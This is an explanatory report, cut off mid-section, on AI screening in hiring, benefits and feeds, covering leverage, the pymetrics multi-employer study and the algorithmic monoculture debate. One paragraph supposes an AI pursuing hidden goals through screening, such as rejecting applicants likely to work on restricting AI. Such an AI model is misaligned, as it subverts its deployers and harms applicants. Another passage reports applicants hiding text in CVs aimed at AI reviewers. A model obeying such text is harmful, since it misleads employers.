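# AI gatekeepers in hiring, public benefits and social media, and the power they hold

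## What screening systems decide and when that amounts to power

AI gatekeepers are computer systems that help decide whether people get something they need from others, such as a job, a payment or an audience. Employers use them to pick which applicants a recruiter will look at. Welfare agencies use them to pick which claims an investigator should check, and social media companies use them to order the posts in each user's feed. Much of this gatekeeping, especially in hiring, happens in screening, the early stage that determines which cases in a large pool someone will consider further.

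One system may involve several organisations. The deployer is the employer, agency or platform that uses it on people. The vendor builds it and sells it to deployers. A vendor may build on a general AI model, such as a large language model, that a separate company (the model developer) trained.

Whoever controls a screening system can change what happens to the people it screens. How much power this gives them varies widely. It depends on the software, but at least as much on how many people must be screened, where else they can go, and whether anyone will hear their complaints.

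### From data to a decision

In all three kinds of system, a model turns data about a person or a post into a number. A rule then turns that number into an action, which either the software or a staff member carries out.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the hiring vendor pymetrics screens applicants. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The vendor trains the model by comparing the play of at least 50 people who already do the job with random profiles from its database. In the standard version, the system labels applicants who score above 0.5 "recommend" and those who score below it "do not recommend". Employers typically reject the second group.

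A benefits agency might use a claimant's income, household and payment history to estimate the chance that the claim is wrong. Claims with an estimate above some threshold go to an investigator, who may delay payment while reviewing them.

A feed usually ranks posts. The platform's model might estimate how likely a particular user is to like, answer or share each available post, combine the estimates into a score, and sort the posts by it. Hardly anyone sees the post ranked four-hundredth, even though nobody rejected it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that because almost anyone can now publish, the contest is now over who gets attention, and that boosting some posts in effect suppresses the rest.

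Suppose a screening system estimates how good five applicants are and scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. Somebody then chooses the threshold, or cut-off score. If they set it at 0.5, three applicants go through. If they raise it to 0.6, only two do, although the applicant at 0.55 is exactly as good as before.

The selection rate is the share of a group's applications that pass. If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, the rates are 60% and 45%. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by that of the most selected group, or 45/60 = 0.75. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the four-fifths rule). Bommasani and colleagues, following guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, count a gap as adverse impact only if it is also too large to attribute to chance, which they define as a z-statistic of at least 1.96 in absolute value. The gap in this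 example meets that requirement, with a z-statistic of about 2.1. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and 12 men and 9 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the z-statistic would be only about 0.95, so the gap would not count as adverse impact.

An impact ratio compares groups but doesn't show whether the right individuals passed, which requires counting errors. In fraud detection, the error that hurts honest people is the false positive, a legitimate claim that the system flags as suspect. If 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest claims (49) will send investigators 64 claims. About three in four of those come from honest people, even though the model classified about 95% of all claims correctly. The share of flagged claims that are honest rises as fraud becomes rarer.

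### Lewin's gatekeepers

The idea of the gatekeeper comes from wartime research on food. In 1942 a team under the psychologist Kurt Lewin interviewed 107 housewives in a midwestern American town to find out why people eat what they eat. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin observes that someone in the family eats most of the food that reaches the table, so he asks how it gets there. It arrives through channels: the shop, the garden, home canning and deliveries. At each stage of a channel, someone lets the food in or keeps it out. In every group Lewin studied, the wife controlled all the channels except the garden, so anyone who wanted to change a family's diet would have to influence her decisions.

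Much of this carries over to software. Lewin noticed that when one channel closes, people turn to others, so a gatekeeper's power depends on which other channels are open. If cooking at home becomes difficult, for example, families may eat out more. He also noticed that people with no direct control can influence what passes through a channel. Husbands and children rarely controlled one, but wives considered their families' tastes when they shopped and cooked.

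According to White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964), Lewin later said that either impartial rules or a gatekeeper governs a gate, and that in the second case a person or group is "in power". White's own study, first published in 1950, followed the wire editor of a midwestern morning newspaper for a week. The editor received roughly 12,400 column inches of agency news and printed 1,297, about a tenth, for some 30,000 families. He kept the rejected copy and wrote his reasons on it. The reason was very often lack of space, but other notes read "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides".

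Screening software does not fit either side of Lewin's distinction. It applies one rule to everybody, as an impartial system would, but someone chose the training examples, the thing to predict and the threshold. Those choices affect every case, and researchers have no rejected items with written reasons to study. Human gatekeepers don't always exercise judgement either. White recounts that Walter Gieber's 1956 study of 16 wire editors in Wisconsin found them passive and not truly critical in examining incoming copy.

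### What raises leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change what people get, or how they behave, by controlling a decision they cannot easily avoid or contest. The effect on behaviour matters as much as the effect on what people get, and it can come before any decision, as when job applicants rewrite their CVs for a machine reader.

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks can be used to grade such control. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to algorithms. A bottleneck is a point where access to opportunities narrows, and its severity depends on its pervasiveness and strictness. Pervasiveness is the range of people and opportunities it affects. Strictness is how directly it controls them, from an absolute bar to a strong or weak preference. A test that every employer requires and nobody can get around would be both highly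 pervasive and highly strict.

The most obvious source of a screening system's power is its reach. In *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*, the law professor Ajunwa observes that one biased manager can do only limited damage, whereas a tool that culls thousands of CVs applies the same bias to all of them. The same is true of any preference, good or bad, that someone builds into the tool.

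A screening system's power also depends on whether people can go elsewhere. A rejected jobseeker can try another employer, but a benefit claimant usually cannot try another state, and a person who leaves a social network leaves their followers behind. Jain and colleagues argue that having several decision-makers helps only if their decisions would differ. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Companies that share a vendor do not necessarily share a model, and it is disputed whether such sharing, known as algorithmic monoculture, shuts the same people out everywhere.

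People also need to know why a decision was made, or at least that it was made. An applicant who knows why they failed can correct a mistake, apply differently or find others with the same complaint. But in a 2026 survey of Irish jobseekers by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 39% of those who had an AI interview never heard back from the employer, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).

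A right of appeal lowers leverage if the person who hears the appeal sees the case and can change the result. In a survey of American hiring, the vendor ICIMS (2026) found that when recruiter and software disagree, the recruiter's judgement prevails in 58% of organisations. In another American poll, which appears in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. Both findings can be true, because recruiters can overrule only the recommendations they see.

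The last factor is how many people it takes to change the way cases are decided. A minister who wanted to change the decisions of 200 caseworkers, each with their own habits, would have to persuade or replace many of them, and some would object. If one threshold governs every case, a single employee may be able to change it in an afternoon, and claimants would have no way to notice.

None of these conditions alone gives a screening system power. A site that recommends films may reach millions of people, but a bad recommendation wastes only an evening of a user's time.

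### Why a fair gate can still be a point of control

Leverage concerns who can change the outcomes of screening. It is easy to confuse with bias, which concerns how those outcomes are distributed, because the best-known complaints about screening are about discrimination.

Jain and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In a society with only two roles, warriors get all the good things, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes one. The contest favors warriors' children, who arrive better fed and better trained. Raising every child in the same academy from birth would remove that advantage, but Fishkin argues that something would still be wrong, because anyone without a talent for javelins would have no way to live well. The gate would still be too severe, even if it treated every child the same. Jain and colleagues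 conclude that severity alone can justify intervention, but that an illegitimate gate needs fixing too.

They also give a contrasting case, a rich society in which one algorithm distributes everything, 99% of people do well by it, and the excluded 1% changes each year. They think this society can have the kind of pluralism that matters, because many kinds of people get repeated chances at things they value, and a variety of decision-makers is useful only as a means to that. This seems right as an account of opportunity, but it leaves out the power of whoever maintains the algorithm, who could fill next year's 1% with their critics. That possibility would give everyone else a reason to stay on good terms with the maintainer.

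The more familiar case is a gatekeeper who is unfair but has little power. A café owner who hires by prejudice wrongs the people turned away and may well break the law, but has little leverage over their lives so long as other cafés hire differently. Unfairness and power need different remedies, because equalising selection rates leaves the same gatekeeper in control, and adding other gatekeepers doesn't make a prejudiced one fair.

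### Who might hold the leverage

The deployer is the obvious candidate for holding this power, because it decides whether to use a system and what happens to those who fail. At pymetrics, clients influenced the model mainly by choosing which current employees would serve as examples of success. But deployers may not know how well the systems they have bought work. In a survey of 1,908 human resources professionals by SHRM, their American professional association, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

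A vendor can alter the decisions of many deployers at once. Ajunwa calls the automated hiring platform a *tertius bifrons*, a two-faced third party, because it presents itself to jobseekers as a convenience but only the employer can customise it. The platform also has its own interest in remaining the broker between employers and jobseekers. The law has long held employers liable for employment discrimination, and she argues that it should consider making vendors share that liability.

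Of the three companies, the model developer has the widest potential reach, because a change to its model could affect every product built on it. Jain and colleagues warn that widely adapted models may standardise errors across many uses. But the developer does not set the employer's threshold, may not know that a given screen exists, and probably knows the least of the three about any single decision.

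People can manipulate screening systems they do not run. A quarter of employers in another Greenhouse survey had seen applicants hide text in their CVs aimed at AI reviewers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. An applicant who does this gains an interview at most. The stakes are larger on social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes coordinated attacks on ranking systems, some by states, that have undermined the reliability of the information people receive.

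The last and most speculative candidate is the AI system itself. A model that favours some applicants because its training data did so is repeating a pattern without pursuing an aim. To hold leverage in its own right, a system would need goals that none of the people responsible for it had chosen, and it would have to use its screening decisions to advance them, for example by rejecting applicants likely to work on restricting AI. Wide reach, unexplained decisions and the absence of appeal would increase its leverage too, because they would protect a hidden aim just as they protect a dishonest vendor.

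### How common AI screening is

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to nearly all. Much of the spread probably comes from whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use.

SHRM's December 2025 survey, whose estimates are among the more cautious, found that 39% of organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of small ones. Even the recruiting figure overstates the use of AI for screening, because SHRM's later summary (2026) lists writing job adverts among the common uses, along with sifting CVs and matching candidates to posts.

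Companies that sell to the hiring market report higher use of AI. In a survey of over 400 American recruitment leaders and practitioners by ICIMS and Aptitude Research, 69% reported using AI, most commonly for screening, but only 18% said they used it broadly across hiring. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that 79% of 1,000 American hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius, a CV-writing service, said they used AI, mostly for administrative and early-stage tasks. A Greenhouse survey of recruiters and hiring managers in the UK and Ireland, covered by TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, also found 79%. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm, but did not measure this themselves.

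Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office found that 7.8% of enterprises used it for business administration. These figures are hard to reconcile with four in five employers screening by AI. They are more consistent with large employers doing so and most small firms not. Since large employers also attract more applications, the share of applications screened by AI is probably higher than the share of employers that use it for screening.

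Greenhouse found that only one application in 20 reaches an interview. Recruiters facing a large pile of applications would reject most of them with or without software, so the ratio alone does not establish The Irish Times's claim that AI filters account for the vast majority of rejections. Ophir Samson, Greenhouse's head of voice AI, argues that most applicants never had the chance to talk to a human. He has a product to promote, but he may still be right about what applicants have lost. He does not address who sets the screening criteria.

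All these surveys concern hiring. In public benefits and social media, how many people a single system covers matters more than what percentage of organizations use one, because one agency may handle a benefit for a whole country and a few companies own most of the large platforms.

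## One vendor's tests at 156 employers

Researchers can use surveys to count the employers that use AI, but to learn whether a person who fails one employer's screen also fails the next, they need records that follow the same people across employers. Hiring vendors hold such records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained some from pymetrics and published their analysis at a conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2026. They believe it is the first study of how one vendor's algorithms treated the same applicants at many employers.

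The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. About half of the 156 employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The positions included jobs for warehouse labourers, financial analysts and software developers, and drew 2,404 applications each on average. The vendor provided the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from a draft but not edit or veto the findings.

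### From games to a recommendation

Pymetrics judges applicants by how they play its online games. In one, players pop balloons, and pymetrics uses the results to estimate their appetite for risk. The software records thousands of details of each person's play. The model that scores applicants receives no name, CV, race or gender.

Each model learns from people who already do the job, so an applicant's score reflects how much they play like those employees, not how well they would do the job. If the employees happen to share a style of play unrelated to their work, applicants who play that way may still score higher.

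Bommasani and colleagues always used the standard split at 0.5 between "recommend" and "do not recommend", though some clients ask for finer grades, such as a "highly recommend" tier or five bands. On average, the models rated 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". The researchers count these as rejections because recruiters are unlikely to read thousands of applications for one position. But they have no records of interviews or hires, so they cannot say how often employers overruled the software or how many recommended applicants got a job.

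The platform stores each applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days, during which the applicant cannot play the games again. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. If someone plays badly because they are ill or distracted, those results will therefore count in their applications to every other pymetrics client during that period.

People who apply to two pymetrics clients get the same score twice only if both clients use the same model, a condition Lichtenberg (2026) leaves out in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers, but very few applicants were scored by the same model at two of them. Usually, different models weighed the same game results differently. An applicant could still fail under both models if, for example, both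 gave higher scores for quick reactions and the applicant was slow.

### Why the pooled figures hid racial gaps

The company tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it, and its researchers had found no racial gap large enough to violate the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.90.

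An outside audit for New York City's hiring law found a similar figure. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, the last year of the study. Pymetrics did the testing, and BABL AI checked it. The impact ratio for the 55,127 Black applicants was 0.915. The platform passed, but BABL AI said it was not certifying the model as free of bias.

These figures all combine many jobs, whereas US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. Combining jobs can hide gaps, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each job. For the warehouse job, 70 Black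 and 50 White applicants pass. For the finance job, 40 Black and 60 White applicants pass. In total, 110 of 200 people in each group pass, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.0. For the finance job alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 40/60, or 0.67.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. With so many positions, a few would look discriminatory by chance, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter test designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. The table gives their results.

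| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would rise from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of those tested. With the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

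About 26% of applications from Black applicants (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact, but many of those applications passed, and others would have failed even with equal selection rates. To estimate the loss, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more would have passed if the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as applicants from the most selected group. They found that 11,513 more would have passed, or about 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320, or about 3.8% of all their applications.

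Adding 7.5 percentage points to the pooled Black selection rate would bring it to about 60%, slightly above the White rate. So the disadvantage was concentrated in a limited set of jobs, and pooling averaged it with the rest. But few of the real positions were mirror images like the warehouse job, since only four had adverse impact on White applicants. Smaller advantages for Black applicants in other positions may have offset the gaps. Black applicants may also have applied more often for jobs where most people pass, which would raise their pooled rate even if no position favoured them.

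Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, two possible explanations for these gaps. The games contain no questions about race, but she suspects that some behaviour in them acts as a proxy for it. A friend had pointed out to her that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal, which could affect how they play the balloon game. She also suspects that the employees used as examples of success are not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but Bana calls the first a guess, and the data do not include the make-up of the employers' workforces.

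The study also cannot show whether the games made hiring less fair. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that such tools "increase racial bias", but Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. To support that claim, researchers would need to know how the same employers would have treated the same applicants without pymetrics.

Other ways of screening produce racial gaps too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. Bommasani and colleagues cite the study's estimate that applicants with such names faced discrimination in 7% of positions. That figure is not comparable to the 10.6% because the study varied the names on otherwise similar applications, while an impact ratio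 compares real applicants, who may differ in other ways.

About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm. They very likely undercounted the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who did not report their race applied for different jobs or played the games differently.

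The legal meaning of the gaps is also uncertain. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the same business need. Many applicants were outside the United States, and the most common home city was London, so for some positions the US four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

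Harver now owns pymetrics, and the platform is still in use. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the platform passed another BABL AI audit in July 2025, on data from 2024. Black applicants now had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for White applicants. The models may well have improved, but the audit again pooled many positions, so it cannot show whether gaps remain in particular jobs.

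### Rejection by every screen

Impact ratios compare groups, but Bommasani and colleagues also measured how often the software turned down the same person everywhere they applied, which the researchers call systemic rejection. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

The observed 4% lies between two extremes, as one would expect from models that are related but not identical. If ten screens each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the chance of failing all ten would be 0.418^10, or about 0.016%, which is roughly one person in 6,000. If all ten employers used the same screen and the same stored results, anyone who failed one would fail them all, so 41.8% of applicants would be rejected by every employer.

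This is arithmetic on an average, and it is not the baseline that Bommasani and colleagues used. Theirs takes account of the positions each person actually applied to. If those positions have selection rates *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₖ, the chance of failing all of them independently is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

Someone who applies to three positions that turn down 30%, 50% and 60% of applicants would have a 9% chance of being rejected from all three. The researchers average this chance over everyone who sent the same number of applications. The average can be well above the simple figure, because people who apply mainly for selective jobs are much more likely to be rejected repeatedly.

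Systemic rejection was still more common than independence would predict under this more careful baseline, and the difference was far too large to attribute to chance. The rate fell roughly exponentially as people sent more applications, but more slowly than the baseline. The observed rate was 10% at four applications and 4% at ten, a relative drop of about 14% for each extra application. If the screens were independent and each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the rate would drop by 58% for each extra application.

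The figure for ten applications is based on few people. About 84% of applicants sent only one application through pymetrics, and 522 sent exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people sent that many. Neither group was necessarily unable to find work, since the records omit applications to employers that did not use pymetrics.

Sharing a vendor also doesn't explain every excess rejection. Applicants differ in ability, so ten employers with separate tests would still tend to reject the same weak candidates if the tests were any good. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the models picked good employees. There may also be a selection effect, because people who get a job usually stop applying. Those who send ten applications may therefore include an unusually large share of people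 the models tend to reject.

To test whether the pattern was specific to employers that share a vendor, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed data that Kline and colleagues had collected between October 2019 and April 2021. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. Of the 124 fictitious people who had sent ten applications, 3.2% heard from no employer, compared with a baseline of 6.4%. However many applications people had sent, the rates at which they heard from no employer were statistically indistinguishable from those expected if employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess in their own data may be specific to assessment by a single vendor.

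The comparison is suggestive but has a serious weakness. Kline and his co-authors designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had few strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants vary much more, so their results at different employers would be correlated even without a common vendor. The fictitious applicants also sought only entry-level jobs. A better comparison would follow real people through several unrelated screens.

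Applicants can also be rejected everywhere when employers decide independently. Among the fictitious people with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, nearly three times the share of pymetrics applicants who failed four screens. Employers contacted applicants in only about a quarter of cases, whereas pymetrics recommended more than half, and contact comes later in the hiring process than a recommendation. The pymetrics data stand out for how closely one result predicts the next.

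### Would other jobs have let them through?

An algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input, so Bommasani and colleagues could also simulate applications that nobody had sent. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run the applicants' stored test results through its models. Because the company's software had changed over the years, they got usable results for 939 people and 495 models.

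Even the worst performer among these people passed 52 models, about 11% of the total. The models differed enough that nobody was rejected by all of them. This is reassuring about the software, but of limited use to jobseekers, who cannot apply for every job in every country and do not know which models would pass them.

The researchers therefore simulated a more realistic job search. They expanded each person's list of models to include any that had screened someone who shared a model with that person. If you applied to a bank, and other applicants to that bank also applied to an insurer, the insurer's model would be added to your list. The average list grew from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each list, treating each draw as one application.

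In the simulation, the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The exact number deserves little weight because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, but the gap between 25 and ten is substantial. The simulation avoids the selection effect among real repeat applicants because the researchers decided how many applications each person sent. It still cannot separate the effect of a common vendor from that of real differences in ability.

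Twenty-five applications is far more than the average of 1.24 that people sent through pymetrics. Passing a model would also only get them to a recruiter, who might still reject them. Applying to employers that use other vendors would probably help more than sending the same stored results to more pymetrics clients, although nobody has comparable data on how much different vendors' screens agree.

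These results all concern one company's games and the models it used before 2023. Screens that read CVs or run on large language models could produce larger or smaller gaps. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the vendors hold the records and decide who may study them. Bana told Smith that, as far as her team knows, no other independent researchers have had this kind of access. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. Harver did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment.

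## The dispute over whether shared screening shuts people out

In the pymetrics data, more people failed every screen they faced than chance would predict. Critics of algorithmic monoculture fear that this could happen across a whole industry. Employers adopt the same tool, or similar ones, because it costs less and picks better candidates than their old method. Any tool misjudges some people, and a shared tool misjudges the same people every time. Those people then fail everywhere, which harms them far more than one rejection would.

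Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that employers will still fill their vacancies, so just as many people will find work. Both sides argue mostly from models and thought experiments.

### Why employers might share a tool that serves them badly

One might expect employers to drop a shared tool if it led to worse hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show why they might keep it. (Manish Raghavan is an author of both papers.)

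In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

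In an invented example of what can go wrong, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to any employer, and every ranking is either exactly right or exactly backwards. Each recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time, and the algorithm does so 88% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
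| Its own recruiter | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| The algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each then gets 5.40, less than the 5.48 it would have had if both had kept their recruiters. The shared ranking is backwards 12% of the time, and when it is, both firms miss the best candidate. Two independent recruiters both get the order backwards only 4% of the time.

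Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. The second is that the firm hiring later does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because that rival is more likely to leave good candidates behind.

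They illustrate the first condition with a committee that needs to hire two people. It could take the top two from one meeting, or hire one and meet again the next day to rank the remaining candidates afresh. If the condition holds, the second meeting will produce a better second hire on average. Firms that share an algorithm lose this benefit because they all hire from the same ranking. The paper compares the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower even though each driver has good reason to take it.

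The theorem does not imply that shared algorithms usually lower the quality of hires. In the example above, a shared algorithm would produce better hires than the recruiters if it were right 90% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan also cite later work by Kleinberg and others on firms that can choose freely between shared and independent rankings. Even in the worst case, the total value of these firms' hires is at least half the best possible, and it is often much closer to the best.

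The model measures the quality of hires, so it does not test whether anyone gets shut out. But it removes one possible defence of shutting people out: that employers must at least be getting better staff in exchange.

### From one bad rule to a closed industry

The moral objection draws heavily on the work of Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, who in 2022 called algorithms that dominate a sector "algorithmic leviathans". Suppose an employer's model has learnt to reject people who list chess as a hobby, because the few chess players in its training data happened to be poor workers. The rule is arbitrary, since it doesn't help the employer find good staff. Creel and Hellman argue that this arbitrariness alone does not wrong the chess players, because the employer has served its own interests badly and the players can apply elsewhere.

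If every employer uses the same rule, the applicants it rejects can't turn to another employer. Creel and Hellman think this loss of alternatives is what makes the practice wrong. The rule's arbitrariness matters because nobody can defend the exclusion by pointing to better hires, though they think even a useful rule might not justify shutting someone out of a whole sector. Their objection holds even if the rejected applicants belong to no legally protected group, in which case an audit of selection rates by race and sex could find nothing wrong. Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman even propose a legal ban on one company's algorithm dominating hiring or lending.

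Hedden and Raghavan also recall the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil publicized. Employers repeatedly rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but their mistakes typically differ from one recruiter to the next, as Creel (2025) points out in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*.

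In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose that sharing only components of a system, such as training data or an underlying model, is enough to make the same people fail more often. They call this outcome homogenisation and measure it by dividing the share of people who fail every system by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 20% of people, 4% would be expected to fail both. If 10% do, the measure is 2.5.

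Researchers tested the effect of shared data using German credit records and US census data. They trained models to predict different things, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same dataset. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though overall error rates were nearly identical. An employer that checked only its own tool's accuracy would therefore miss the effect. The census results also showed more homogenisation for individuals than for racial groups.

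Experiments on whether systems built on the same model make the same mistakes gave mixed results. When systems had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those built on a shared model, CLIP, failed on the same photographs less often than systems trained from scratch. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's much larger training set kept the systems built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. In language tasks, the systems that left the shared model unchanged had the most failures in common, as expected. These experiments measured classification errors, and none involved hiring, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens to jobseekers.

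Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to explain why it matters if the same people fail everywhere. Anderson holds that people in a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. Exclusion from all work threatens that equality, though losing one job does not. Bommasani and colleagues concede that some people must fail everywhere if there are more candidates than jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan build their reply on that fact.

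### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan consider the extreme case in which algorithms rank all the candidates and make every hiring decision. They reason that if complete reliance on one ranking does little harm, partial reliance probably does little harm too.

Suppose 90 firms share a ranking of 100 candidates, and each hires one person in turn. The first firm turns down the runner-up, but the second firm hires them because the first has taken the top candidate. Ten people end up without jobs, and that number would be the same if each firm used a different ranking.

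Using different screening models does not create more jobs. The idea that it gets more people hired comes from imagining a fixed pass mark. If two firms use different models and hire everyone who scores above 0.5, more people will pass at one firm or the other, but the firms will need extra jobs to hire them all. The pymetrics models did use a fixed mark, but recruiters who get more recommended applicants and no more vacancies must turn more of them down.

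The paper gives an example in which two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. Firm 1 chooses first, and all six possible rankings of the candidates are equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job only when C comes last, which happens in two of the six rankings (ABC and BAC).

If the firms rank separately, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. C misses out in these cases:

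- Firm 1 puts A first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (3 rankings), which gives 6 combinations.
- Firm 1 puts B first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 puts A above C (3 rankings), which gives another 6.

The total is 12 of 36, so C's risk is one in three either way. But the rankings can change who misses out. If both firms rank the candidates ABC, C misses out, but if Firm 2 ranks them ACB, A and C get the jobs and B misses out.

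A shared ranking might still be more likely than separate rankings to exclude an entire racial group. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, a shared ranking would have to put the whole group in the bottom ten to exclude it, and it seems much less likely that 90 separate algorithms would all do so. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can miss out under separate rankings without coming near the bottom of any of them. For example, someone whom all 90 firms rank second will have no job if each firm ranks a different person first.

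Whether shared or separate algorithms are riskier for groups depends on how the available algorithms are biased. If every one of them ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one will certainly exclude a group, while using separate ones may not. If none has such a bias, a shared ranking cannot exclude a whole group, but separate rankings still could, through an unlucky combination of choices. According to the paper, neither assumption is obviously more realistic. Settling the question requires evidence about actual hiring tools.

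They also reject the idea that a shared ranking must keep the same people out of work year after year. A decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, whereas hiring under separate rankings can be slow to change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates ABC and Firm 2 ranks them CBA. A and C get the two jobs, and B misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again.

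They also think it is unclear whether jobseekers have more control over their prospects when firms rank applicants separately. Under separate rankings, sending more applications improves a person's chance of a good match, but people who can send more tend to be wealthier. A single simple algorithm gives everyone the same target, which may encourage applicants to raise their scores without becoming better at the job.

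The reply is persuasive about how many people find work if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that firms using the same ranking might pursue the same candidates, causing some searches to fail, and that real candidates do not apply to every firm. Nobody has measured how many vacancies go unfilled for these reasons. The argument also depends on people competing for a limited number of places. A benefits agency has no vacancies to fill, so when it wrongly refuses one claimant, another does not necessarily gain.

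### What firms lose by agreeing

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared ranking wastes information. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which each algorithm scores a candidate as

score = true value + random error.
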